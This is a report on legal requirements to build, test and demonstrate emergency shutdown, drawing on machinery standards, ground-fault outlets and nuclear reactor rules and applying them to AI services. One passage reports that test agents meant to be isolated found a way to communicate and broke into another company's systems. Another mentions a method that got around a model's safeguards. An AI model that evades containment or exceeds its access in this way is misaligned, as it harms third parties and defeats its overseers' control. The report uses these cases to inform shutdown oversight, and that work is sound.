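# Legal requirements to test or demonstrate emergency shutdown, from machinery to AI

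## What a shutdown law can require: a capability, a test or a demonstration

An emergency shutdown stops a system quickly, outside its normal operation, to prevent or limit harm. Examples include the red button on a lathe, the rods that drop into a reactor core, the valves that close over an oil well, and the control that cancels a trading firm's open orders. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, traces legal requirements for such stops back to 1893, when the US Congress made interstate railroads fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. Such requirements are still uncommon for artificial intelligence. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in seven.

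Writing such a requirement is harder than it looks because an emergency stop is rarely used. Drivers notice when their brakes go soft because they use them every day, but a shutdown valve can seize without anyone noticing until it is needed. Engineers call a fault in a standby safety device a hidden failure if it stays unnoticed until a test or an emergency reveals it. A hidden failure causes harm only in combination with a second event. According to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the chance that such a fault is present keeps rising until a test reveals it and someone repairs it. Engineers have formulas for how fast that chance rises, and they can use them to work out how often to test.

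The ground-fault outlet in many American bathrooms is a household example of the problem. It compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back and cuts the power when the two differ, since the missing current may be passing through a person. In 1999 the makers of these outlets began to hear of units that did not work. Their trade association, NEMA, had home inspectors test 2,680 ground-fault devices in 1,090 homes (*GFCI Field Test Survey Report*, 2001). Greene analyzed the results for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in *Analysis of GFCI Data* (2004) and found that 8.3% of the outlets did not work, along with 14.4% of a much smaller sample of circuit breakers with the same function. The failure rate for outlets was 2.9% in homes less than two years old and 13.5% in homes of twenty years or more. Greene knew only the age of the house, not of the device, and suspected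 that houses up for inspection are in better shape than most, so the true rate may well be higher. Most households with a failed outlet presumably kept using it without knowing that its protection no longer worked.

### The shutdown path and the safe state

The shutdown path includes everything between the first sign of danger and the confirmed stop. It has five links: detection, decision, command, execution and confirmation. A person or sensor detects the danger, and a person or program decides that it warrants a stop. A command carries that decision to the part that can act on it, that part stops the system, and a check confirms that the system has stopped. The path fails if any one link fails. In the outlet, a sensor detects the imbalance, a circuit compares it with a threshold, a signal releases a latch, the contacts open, and a lamp plugged into the socket goes dark.

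People often forget to plug in a lamp, which would show whether the test had cut the power. The outlet has a test button that sends a small leak of about 5 milliamperes through a built-in resistor, and the makers' instructions call for a test every month, according to eLCOSH's *Why GFCIs Fail*, a page in an online library on construction safety. In *Consumer Opinion Forum, Survey #2*, a survey on the Commission's website, Smith (2009) questioned people who thought they knew, or might know, how to run this test. They were asked to suppose that they had unplugged everything and pressed the test button, and that the reset button had popped out. Would the outlet protect them from a shock? Of those who answered, 77% said yes, taking the popped button as proof that the power was off. Only 13% correctly answered that there was not enough information, since with nothing plugged in, nobody can see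 whether the power went off. The respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample, though Smith expected them to be more alert to safety than the general public.

The decision link can fail even when the machinery works. Perez recounts a death at a transit station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the foot of an escalator, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman that July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but testing only the button would not have explained the first man's death.

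Confirming a shutdown also requires a defined safe state, the condition a system must reach and hold for the shutdown to count as complete. The process industry's standard defines it as "State of the process when safety is achieved", as quoted in a glossary from Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls. This is nearly circular, and probably has to be, because the safe state depends on the system. For the outlet, it is a socket with no power. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to avoid. With AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through other software, Perez points to scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, which continue after the halt unless someone closes each of them. If a statute requires a system to stop but doesn't define the safe state, the operator can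 decide what counts as a complete shutdown.

### One clause, drafted three ways

A shutdown law can impose three different duties. A capability duty requires the operator to have a means of stopping the system, but does not prescribe any proof that it works. A test duty requires the operator to test all or part of the shutdown path at set times and record the result. A demonstration duty requires the operator to show a regulator or an independent assessor that the shutdown works.

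Take an invented example, a law for companies that run large AI services. The capability version is the shortest:

> The operator shall maintain the means to bring the service to its safe state within fifteen minutes.

Under this clause, the regulator doesn't learn whether the means of shutdown exist or work until there is an emergency. The operator may not know either, since a failure can stay hidden until then. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill of this type that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress, would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut their systems down, with confirmation and audit only after a shutdown order.

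A capability duty is still worth something. It costs little and interrupts nothing, and it gives a court something to enforce afterwards. It also makes companies build a stop where none exists, and some evidence suggests that this gap is real. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in roughly 80%. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing in cases of physical harm and of agents was mostly the technical capacity, and a capability duty addresses exactly that. For informational, economic and societal harms it was mostly the legal authority to act, which no amount of equipment supplies. (Model-made coding of a database that people fill with incidents they happen to hear about supports a rough pattern, hardly more.)

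The test version reads:

> The operator shall shut the service down at least once every three months, starting with a simulated alarm and ending in a confirmed safe state, and shall record the time taken, every fault found and its repair.

Under this clause, the operator knows how the shutdown path performed on the last test date, and the regulator can find out by asking for the record. But the operator writes that record and chooses the test conditions, so a company that wants a good result can run the test on a quiet Sunday morning with its best engineers at their desks. The clause also has no provision for what happens after a failure, so an operator could record one every quarter, repair it each time and still comply.

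The demonstration version changes who has to act first:

> The operator shall not run the service unless, within the past twelve months, an independent assessor has watched it reach its safe state within fifteen minutes and the regulator has accepted the assessor's report.

When the law requires a demonstration, the regulator learns how the shutdown works before the service runs, from someone other than the operator, and an operator who demonstrates nothing may not operate. However, the regulator needs enough competent staff to judge the assessor's report, and once it has accepted the report, it will find it awkward to admit that the shutdown was poor. An operator can also rehearse for the assessor's visit. Finally, the report only shows how the shutdown worked at the time of the demonstration, which may be many months ago.

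The duties overlap in practice. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* treats periodic testing for undetected faults as one of several practices that "contribute to a demonstration" that an operator has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A test can therefore be part of a demonstration, though a demonstration need not include one. Without the words "has watched", an operator could satisfy the invented clause with documents alone. The type of duty determines who learns about the shutdown and when. How much they can learn depends on the evidence the law accepts.

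### What each kind of evidence can reveal

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest by how much of the shutdown path each can cover. The order is a rule of thumb, because a careful component test is better evidence than a sloppy drill.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | What the operator believes and will sign for | The signatory can be sincere and wrong |
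| Design review | Gaps in the plan, such as a stop that nobody has authority to order | The system as built may differ from the plan |
| Component test | A dead part | It leaves the connections between parts untried |
| End-to-end test | A fault anywhere between a simulated alarm and the confirmed safe state | Staff know that it is coming and have already decided to stop |
| Unannounced drill | Whether the people on duty notice the danger and act | Fear of causing real damage restricts how far it can go |
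| Record of a real emergency | How the path performed under real conditions | It comes after the danger, and covers only the links that the event happened to use |

The outlets show how much a component test can miss that an end-to-end test would catch. Electricians removed 90 of the 211 outlets that had failed in people's homes and sent them to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company. Greene reports that 56% of them worked in the laboratory once technicians had wired them correctly. The electricians had identified 13 of the 90 as miswired, and Greene thought they might have missed others. Some of the home inspectors' verdicts may also have been mistaken, and the 90 were not a random sample of the 211. Even so, a bench test would have passed about half of these outlets, which had failed where they were installed. A design review would have done no better, because drawings do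 not show wiring mistakes made during installation.

End-to-end tests can also miss a failure at the decision link, where someone has to decide to stop. Airline pilots must abandon a landing when the approach becomes unstable, but Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project which found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they are trained and have a working way to stop. A test that began with the instruction to abandon the landing would show that the aircraft and crew could carry it out. To learn whether the crew would make that decision themselves, an examiner has to present the danger without pointing it out. This is why the unannounced drill ranks above the end-to-end test, at least for any system in which a person makes the decision.

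HSE lists safety components that operators cannot test in full, including canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would destroy, and equipment whose testing would expose workers to toxic or flammable material. A law that requires an end-to-end test of everything will either impose an impossible duty or be tacitly understood as not meant literally. It seems better to name the parts of the shutdown system that may rely on weaker evidence and to require a reason for each.

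A real emergency tests things that planners did not think of. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez writes that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality and so withdrew both models from everyone. The episode is good evidence that the company could cut off access to models that it hosted itself. It also showed that the company could not cut off foreign nationals alone, which a planned test would probably never have checked. It provides very little evidence about how the company would detect an emergency or decide to shut down a model, because the order came from outside.

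### What older industries can lend to AI

Four older regimes have each worked on part of this problem. Machinery standards define in physical detail what counts as a stop. Reactor licences fix the test interval and the consequence of a failed test in advance. In offshore drilling, a well that is out of control puts loads on the equipment that an ordinary test does not reproduce. Trading is the closest to AI in one respect, because the danger comes from fast software that someone has to decide to switch off while the losses are still growing.

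AI differs from all four in two ways that matter for drafting. One is that software can run in many copies at once. In July 2026 OpenAI, another developer, was testing the hacking skills of some 1,200 AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, by Perez's account. Stopping the intrusion protected Hugging Face but gave it no control over the agents. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically relatively straightforward for AI systems contained within data centres. Because this depends on containment, an operator who wants to prove a shutdown would first have to prove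 where all the copies are.

AI systems also change often. Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly on June 9, 2026, switched it off three days later and restored it worldwide on July 1 with a newly trained filter against the method that had got around its safeguards. A press brake can go years without modification, so successive annual tests of its stop are usually tests of the same machine. An AI service could go through several versions in the invented clause's twelve months, so the clause would also need to say which changes invalidate the last test.

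## Specifying the stop: emergency-stop standards for machinery

A rule that a machine "must stop in an emergency" gives an inspector little to check, because it leaves open who may stop the machine, how fast it has to stop and whether it may start again by itself. Engineers have settled these questions for machinery in published standards. The one on emergency stops is the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

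### Turning "it must stop" into properties

The left column of the table lists the main requirements of ISO 13850. The right column gives example checks, which are not part of the standard.

| Requirement | A check that would expose a breach |
|---|---|
| A single human action starts the stop | Press one button once and do nothing else |
| The stop is available at all times and overrides every other function | Press the button in each operating mode, including setting-up and cleaning |
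| It stays in force until someone resets it by hand | Leave the button down and press start |
| Resetting it does not start the machine | Release the button and wait |
| It leaves other protection working | See whether brakes, clamps and fire suppression still work after the stop |
| It does not replace guards and other safeguards | Cross the emergency stop out of the risk assessment and see whether the other measures are still enough |

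The rules on resetting protect a person who reaches into a machine that has just stopped. Releasing the button only makes a restart possible, and the machine still needs a separate start command. The maker's instructions must also tell users to inspect the machine before they reset it, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a distributor's summary of the standard. A law on AI would need to say explicitly that a shutdown stays in effect until someone resets it and gives a separate start command. The programs that manage servers commonly restart any process that stops, so an AI service could otherwise be running again seconds after someone shut it down.

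A manufacturer may not substitute an emergency stop for a guard, because the stop works only if somebody sees the danger and reaches the button in time. A press can crush a hand before anyone can react. The guard has to keep the hand out, and the emergency stop is a backup for dangers the guard does not prevent.

ISO 13850 requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to weigh up the effects before pressing the button. Someone who fears that the button will wreck the machine or hurt a colleague will hesitate, and the decision link in the shutdown path fails. This requirement would be hard to meet for an AI service that hospitals depend on, since the person with authority to stop it would have good reason to think about the patients first. Requiring the hospitals to have a fallback would probably do more to make that decision easier than a better button would.

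The standard also uses the term "span of control" for how much a button stops. A long production line may have several buttons, each for its own section. In these terms, Anthropic had a single button with a very wide span of control when the order to bar foreign nationals arrived. Legislators who also want narrower stops have to require them in the statute.

### Three stop categories, two of them for emergencies

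How a machine stops is a separate choice. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors and other actuators at once. Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes, and removes it when the machine has stopped.
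- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on afterwards.

An emergency stop may use category 0 or category 1, and the manufacturer chooses between them by assessing the risks. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, notes that it may not use category 2. A machine in a category 2 stop still has power and only its control system keeps it from moving, so the stop gives little protection if the fault is in the control system.

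Cutting a machine's power at once depends on little else working, but it can be more dangerous than keeping the power on while the machine stops. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft revision of ISO 13849-2, includes the removal of energy among its basic safety principles for mechanical systems, but makes an exception where losing energy creates a hazard, such as a clamp releasing the workpiece. A magnetic chuck that loses its current mid-cut can throw the part across the workshop. A heavy drum without power may coast for a long time when its own motor could have braked it in a second or two.

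Category 1 also has a weakness. If the power is cut only after the machine stops, a machine that fails to stop keeps its power. wenglor describes category 1 as a time-delayed disconnection. A fixed delay solves the problem because the power is cut when the time is up, whether or not the machine has stopped.

These categories fit software fairly well. Cutting the electricity to a data centre would be a category 0 stop and could leave half-finished payments or instructions in other companies' systems. Closing open tasks and cancelling scheduled ones before cutting the power would be a category 1 stop, and it would need a deadline for the same reason a machine stop does. Telling an AI agent to pause while it keeps running resembles a category 2 stop, and the halt lasts only as long as the agent keeps following the instruction. Under the machinery rule, such a pause would not count as an emergency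 stop.

### From a design standard to evidence

ISO 13850 is mainly a design standard. It specifies what a manufacturer should build, but the evidence that a particular machine works comes from other documents.

Before sale, the manufacturer validates the safety functions under the two-part standard ISO 13849. *EN ISO 13849-1 validation*, Becker's set of slides for engineers, lists the steps. The engineer reads the design documents, checks that connected parts match in voltage, pressure and data, and analyses possible failures. The engineer then runs a functional test and an extended test, which adds abnormal conditions such as a power cut. IEC 60204-1 has its own functional tests for the finished machine's electrical equipment. The validation procedure used to be in part 2 of ISO 13849, but ISO has moved it to the 2023 edition of part 1, so a law that simply cited "validation under ISO 13849-2"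 would soon refer to a document that doesn't contain the procedure. Drafters who cite a standard should therefore give the edition and state the duty in words.

Validation must also show that the safety function is reliable enough. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions in five performance levels, from a to e, by how often they are likely to fail dangerously. At level d the chance of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour of operation, and at level e below one in ten million. In continuous operation, this means an average of more than 110 years between dangerous failures at level d and more than 1,100 years at level e. *Functional safety*, a guide from the safety-controls maker Pilz, explains that the required level rises with the severity of the possible injury and with how often or how long people are exposed. The safety function must achieve at least the required level.

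Becker finds the level achieved by adding up the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an emergency stop consists of a button, a relay and a pair of switches that cut the motor's power, with dangerous failure rates of 2, 1 and 5 per hundred million hours. The total is 8, which is within level e. Adding a wireless link with a rate of 3 raises the total to 11 and lowers the function to level d, even though each part alone is good enough for level e. The total does not account for the decision to press the button.

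A performance level is always a calculation, because a failure rate of one in a thousand years is too low to observe. The calculation depends on assumptions about how long parts last and about diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. If these assumptions are wrong, the stop can be much less reliable than its certified level, even when the certificate is in order.

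Periodic tests protect against part of this error. They matter most for interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard, because a fault in a rarely opened guard can stay hidden for years. *EN ISO 14119:2013, the standard for guard interlocking devices*, a trade-press article, reports that the 2013 edition of the interlock standard called for opening and closing such guards by hand every month at level e and every twelve months at level d. The article adds that even a system with two redundant channels needs this test, because some faults appear only when a person opens the guard.

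The most reliable devices need the most frequent tests because a claim of level e depends on redundancy, and redundancy helps only if someone finds the first fault before a second occurs. The possible injury is also severe, which is why the level is high.

Europe's certification bodies recommend the same intervals for the wider group of two-channel safety systems whose outputs are moving contacts. A drive manual on ManualsLib, an online manual collection, lists emergency stop buttons among the typical devices concerned. According to the manual, the interval depends on the safety level the risk requires, not the level the equipment achieves. This detail is worth copying, because otherwise a company that built a better stop than required would have to test it more often.

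Test intervals can also vary greatly with how often a safety function is used. For a safety function in one of its motor drives, ABB, a Swiss-Swedish maker of electrical equipment, allows up to twenty years between proof tests if the machine uses the function often, but only one year if it uses it rarely. ABB still advises a yearly check in both cases. Such intervals are calculated from failure-rate formulas, with some margin added for caution.

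### How European law makes the standards count

ISO cannot compel anyone to follow its standards, but in Europe they acquire legal force through *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has already certified a safety relay under the new rules, and the certificate takes legal effect on that date.

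The Regulation sets "essential health and safety requirements", which are binding but general. One that is useful for drafting a test duty covers safety functions that a user could test. The manufacturer must design the machine so that the user can test them, and must supply any special equipment needed, with a description of the procedure where appropriate. A factory cannot run monthly tests on a machine that cannot be tested safely, and an operator would have the same problem with an AI service whose only shutdown command would take every customer offline.

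Harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, a manufacturer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers, as ISO (2014) explained under the old directive in the European edition of its interlock standard. The authorities then accept that the machine complies unless they find evidence that it does not. A manufacturer may ignore the standard but must then show in some other way that the machine is safe. If no suitable standard arrives in time, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect. Lawmakers therefore don't have to decide details such as how a button should latch, but the committees that write the standards gain a good deal of power.

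Who checks the result depends on the machine. For most machines the manufacturer checks it alone, under a procedure the Regulation calls internal production control, and then signs a declaration, which must state that it has "demonstrated" compliance. No outsider needs to have watched anything or read the file before the machine goes on sale, so this is not a demonstration in the sense used in the last section.

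For a list of riskier machines, including circular saws and many metal-working presses, the manufacturer may still declare compliance alone, but only if the design follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise the manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Machines on a shorter list need a notified body even if they follow the standards. The Commission puts a category of machines on the shorter list if it carries a serious inherent risk and at least one of these conditions holds: standards are lacking, serious accidents keep happening, manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, or the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain.

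The European Union requires a notified body to assess machinery's safety systems if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The body assesses only those systems, not the rest of the machine. The rule covers a robot that uses machine learning to decide when to stop for a person, but not one that uses it only to stack boxes faster. The manufacturer must also make sure that such a system keeps data on its safety-related decisions for a year and that neither learning nor operators can change its settings in a way that could create a hazard. These rules do not apply to most AI services because they are not machinery. The EU's AI Act has a separate stop provision.

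The invented clause in the last section did not say which changes to an AI service would invalidate the previous test. For machinery, the European Union uses the concept of a "substantial modification", a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan for, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that calls for new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. The definition could work for AI, but a developer who planned every update in advance would never make a substantial modification. It might be better to require a new test after any change to the AI service that could affect the shutdown.

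The Regulation governs the design and sale of machinery. Whether a factory still runs the monthly interlock test six years later depends on separate workplace law and on the factory's own practices.

### A press that passes on paper and fails in use

A press brake bends sheet metal by driving a ram down onto it. In a hypothetical example, a light curtain across the front of the machine stops the ram when a hand breaks its beams. Hinged guard doors with interlock switches close off the sides and back. The manufacturer states a total stopping time of 150 milliseconds: 20 for the light curtain to react, 20 for the relay and 110 for the drive and brake.

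The stopping time determines where the light curtain has to be. SHP, a British safety magazine, explains that nobody may be able to reach a hazard before the machine stops, and that ISO 13855 gives the method for calculating the minimum distance. At its simplest, this is the speed of approach multiplied by the stopping time. The standard assumes 2 metres per second for a hand, so 150 milliseconds gives 300 millimetres. (The full formula adds an allowance for how far a finger can get through the curtain before it reacts.)

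The inspector therefore measures the distance from the curtain to the tools, and the time between something breaking the beams and the ram stopping. The inspector should time many runs under the worst conditions, with the heaviest tool, the highest speed and warm brakes, and use the slowest result. The inspector also presses each emergency stop button, tries to start the press while the button is down, then releases the button and checks that nothing moves.

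Over the next three years the brake wears, and its share of the stopping time grows from 110 to 170 milliseconds. The total is now 210 milliseconds, and a hand covers 420 millimetres in that time. The curtain is still at 300 millimetres, so a hand can reach the tools 60 milliseconds before the ram stops. The declaration still lists the old figure. The press still stops whenever someone tries it, and the extra delay is too small to notice without a timer.

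The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) cover brake tests for press brakes with servo motors. Where the stopping time matters, the press has to test its own brake whenever someone switches it on or changes the operating mode, and also after one hour of work in single strokes or eight hours in automatic operation. The interval is presumably shorter for single strokes because the operator's hands come near the tools at every stroke. The press may test the brake while the ram is at rest, but then the manufacturer has to show that a pass also guarantees the stopping time under worst-case conditions. Without that proof, a pass would show that the brake can hold a stationary ram but not that it can stop a moving one.

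The press can also fail because someone has disabled its protection. The switch on the back door detects a small part called an actuator, which is mounted on the door. A worker who has to open that door forty times a shift may tape a spare actuator to the switch, so that the press behaves as if the door were always shut. Engineers call this defeating the interlock. The final draft of the current interlock standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), counts it as foreseeable if people can do it with everyday objects such as coins, string, wire or adhesive tape. Inspections can miss it because the drawings still show a working interlock and workers can remove the tape beforehand. Pilz warns that the incentive to tamper grows when designers neglect productivity. A door that takes less time to use may therefore help more than extra inspections. The same risk exists for any shutdown that gets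 in the way of work, including an automatic one that keeps cutting off an AI service for false alarms.

A failure is hardest to see when working parts hide a broken one. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 24119, 2015) calls this fault masking. It arises when a manufacturer wires several switches in series, a common way to save cable.

Each guard door on the press has a switch with two contacts, for redundancy. One wire runs through the first contact of every door and back to a safety relay, and a second wire runs through all the second contacts. With every door shut, current flows in both loops. Opening any door should break both loops together. If only one breaks, the relay stops the press and blocks a restart, because the difference between the loops reveals a fault. Now suppose that the first contact in the back door sticks shut:

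1. A worker opens the back door. Only the second loop breaks, so the press stops and the relay blocks a restart, as it should.
2. The worker, looking for the cause, opens a side door as well. Its contacts are sound, and both loops are now open.
3. The worker shuts both doors. Both loops close, which is exactly what the relay would register after a repair, so it allows the press to start with the stuck contact still in place.
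4. Months later the other contact in the back door fails too. Someone opens the door, neither loop breaks, and the press keeps running.

If workers always open the side door first, the relay never detects the stuck contact, because both loops are already open when the back door moves. Altech, a supplier of industrial components, describes the same sequence, in which resetting the relay lets the machine restart with the original fault still there.

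The monthly interlock test can catch the stuck contact, but only if the tester opens one door at a time and restarts the press in between. A tester in a hurry who opens all the doors together will see the press stop and record a pass despite the fault. An AI service could have the same problem if an alarm, a staff member and an outside authority can each trigger the shutdown through a shared command. If a drill sets off all three and the service shuts down, the result shows only that at least one of them works.

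ISO's technical report gives engineers a method for estimating how likely masking is and limits the diagnostic coverage they may claim for switches in series. This can lower the claimed performance level, bringing it closer to the actual one. The method was only advisory until September 2024, when *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the interlock standard ISO 14119, made it mandatory. Manufacturers can avoid masking by running a separate cable to each door or by buying switches that check their own outputs.

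## Scheduling tests and acting on failures: nuclear reactor shutdown systems

An American nuclear power plant has much less freedom to skip tests than a factory, where outsiders are unlikely to notice if the monthly interlock test stops. The plant's operating licence specifies the tests of its shutdown system, how often they are due, what counts as a pass and how many hours the reactor may keep running after a failure.

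The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, publishes a model text of these rules for each main type of reactor. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, last revised in 2021, covers a common design of pressurised-water reactor. The model is not legally binding, but each plant adapts it, and the plant's licence makes the adapted version compulsory. For example, the licence of the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska required the owner to "operate the facility in accordance with the Technical Specifications". Each plant must confirm or replace many of the model's numbers, so the figures below are typical values.

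### From a sensor to a falling rod

Control rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction when they are in the core. In a Westinghouse reactor, electromagnetic grippers hold several dozen clusters of these rods above the fuel. Engineers call a rapid shutdown a trip or a scram, and it happens in four steps:

1. Sensors measure quantities such as neutron flux, pressure and coolant flow. Most of these have two to four separate measuring channels. A channel trips when its reading crosses a set limit, such as a neutron flux equal to 109% of full power.
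2. Two independent sets of logic circuits, called trains, count the tripped channels. When enough of them agree, typically two out of four, each train sends a trip signal.
3. Each signal opens a circuit breaker. The two breakers are in series on the grippers' power supply, so either one can cut the power.
4. The grippers let go and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds.

Operators can also trip the reactor by hand from the control room. The automatic trip needs no human decision, so most of the tests below concern equipment.

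In the NRC's model, the safe state requires a "shutdown margin", the amount by which the reactor falls short of sustaining a chain reaction. Engineers normally calculate this margin by assuming that the most effective rod is stuck fully out of the core, so the shutdown still counts as complete if one rod fails. Because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, the model also distinguishes several shutdown conditions, from hot standby, with the coolant at 350°F (177°C) or more, to cold shutdown, at 200°F (93°C) or less. A failed test can require a plant to reach a specific one of these conditions by a deadline.

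### A duty to build it testable and a duty to test it

The US NRC's General Design Criteria, which are binding on reactor designs, cover testability as well as reliability (NRC, *Criteria for Safety Systems*, 1996). Criterion 21 requires that the plant be able to test its protection system periodically while the reactor is running, including one channel at a time. Without this ability, many tests would have to wait for the next refuelling, commonly 18 months or more away.

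Opening a trip breaker on a running reactor would normally drop the rods, so before testing one, the plant closes a bypass breaker that carries the current around it. The plant must test the bypass breaker before putting it into service. The other train must be in working order throughout, and the bypass may last only about four hours.

The duty to run the tests comes from section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations (current text in the eCFR, *Technical specifications*). Every power reactor licence must contain surveillance requirements, which are tests, calibrations or inspections that assure the quality of the equipment and operation within the licence's limits. The test intervals are in the technical specifications rather than the regulation, so the NRC can adjust them plant by plant without rewriting the law. Part 53, which covers newer reactor designs, repeats the duty in almost the same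 words.

The table shows the main tests for a Westinghouse plant.

| Test | What the plant does | Typical interval | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel check | Compares channels that measure the same quantity | 12 hours | The operator judges whether they agree |
| Channel operational test | Injects a signal as close to the sensor as practicable | 184 days | The channel trips within its allowed value, such as 111.2% of full power for high neutron flux |
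| Actuation logic test | Feeds combinations of inputs into one logic train | 92 days, alternating between trains | The right output for each combination |
| Trip-actuating device test | Opens one trip breaker | 62 days, alternating between breakers | The breaker and both of its trip mechanisms work |
| Channel calibration | Checks a whole channel against known values and adjusts it | 18 months | Readings within the required range and accuracy |
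| Response-time test | Times the path from the sensor to the loss of power at the grippers | 18 months, one channel at a time | Limits that each plant keeps on file |
| Rod movement test | Moves each withdrawn rod at least 10 steps | 92 days | The rod moves freely |
| Rod-drop test | Drops each rod from its highest position | Before restarting, whenever the reactor's lid has been off | 2.2 seconds to reach the dashpot, which slows the rod at the end of its fall |

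When a plant tests parts in turn, each part goes longer than the stated interval between tests. A plant that tests one of its two breakers every 62 days tests each breaker only every 124 days. With four channels, the same rule allows six years between response-time tests of the same channel. Anyone who copies such a schedule should state whether the interval applies to the system or to each part.

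The model text also omits some pass limits. It requires a plant to verify that response times are "within limits" but does not list those limits. Seabrook Station's *Technical Requirements Manual*, which is separate from its technical specifications, has a section for them.

The rod-drop test has the most realistic conditions in the table. The coolant must be at 500°F (260°C) or more with all the main pumps running, because coolant flowing up through the core slows the falling rods. The rods would fall faster in cold, still coolant, so a pass would be weaker evidence that they fall fast enough when the reactor is operating.

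Boiling-water reactors have their own model texts, such as the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications General Electric BWR/4 Plants*. In these reactors, water pressure drives the rods up from below, and a scram-time test takes the place of the rod-drop test. The plant times every rod after a refuelling or a long shutdown, and a sample of rods in between. A rod that takes more than seven seconds to travel almost its full distance counts as inoperable.

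### How partial tests cover the whole path

Each of these tests covers only part of the path from the sensor to the fallen rod, and the definitions in the model text make the parts meet. A calibration includes the sensor where circumstances allow. The channel operational test starts close to the sensor and checks that the channel trips. The logic test starts with inputs like those a channel would send and includes at least an electrical check of the output devices. The breaker test covers the next part. The response-time test ends when the grippers lose their voltage, and the rod-drop test starts timing when that voltage begins to fall.

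The points where tests meet matter as much as the tests, because if one test ended at a connector and the next began on the other side of it, both could pass with the connector broken. The NRC lets a plant test in "sequential, overlapping, or total" steps, but when the plant tests response time, the steps must together measure the whole response time.

The model text explicitly exempts neutron detectors from calibration and response-time tests because a technician cannot easily expose them to a known neutron flux. Instead, every 24 hours the plant calculates the reactor's power from the heat it produces and compares the result with the detector channels' readings. If the calculated power exceeds a channel's reading by more than 2% of full power, the plant must adjust the channel. For certain parts, a plant may also verify response time by another NRC-approved method instead of measuring it.

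### A failed test starts a clock

The part of the reactor rules most useful to other fields is what they require after a failure. Equipment that fails a surveillance requirement is "inoperable", and the licence sets a time within which the plant must repair it, compensate for it or shut down. The legal basis is Section 50.36, under which the owner of a reactor that falls below the minimum level of working equipment must shut it down or follow a remedy that the technical specifications permit.

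The time allowed depends on how much protection is left:

| What has failed | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| One of four channels for high pressure | Set the channel to "tripped" within 72 hours |
| One of the two trip mechanisms on one breaker | Repair it within 48 hours |
| One logic train or one breaker | Repair it within 24 hours |
| A control rod | Confirm the shutdown margin or start restoring it within 1 hour, and reach hot standby within 6 |
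| Both logic trains | Begin to act within 1 hour, reach hot standby within 7 and cold shutdown within 37 |

If the plant misses one of the deadlines in the first three rows, it has six more hours to reach hot standby. Setting a broken channel to "tripped" makes the logic count it as a vote to shut down, so where a trip requires two votes out of four, only one more is needed. The plant may keep running, but an unnecessary shutdown is more likely, which gives the owner a reason to repair the channel soon.

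The invented test clause at the start of this report attached no consequence to a failure. A reactor's licence sets a deadline that starts with each failure, and nobody at the NRC has to decide on a penalty first. The owner accepted these terms before anyone knew which part would fail, so the regulator doesn't have to argue about them when the plant is losing money and its managers are sure the fault is minor. A later section considers the same rule for AI.

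A device counts as "operable" only if the power, cooling, lubrication and controls it needs are also working. By that standard, an emergency command for an AI service would be inoperable whenever the login system it relied on was down. A plant also cannot avoid the consequence of a failed test by not testing, because equipment that staff know to be faulty has failed its surveillance requirement even if nobody has run the test.

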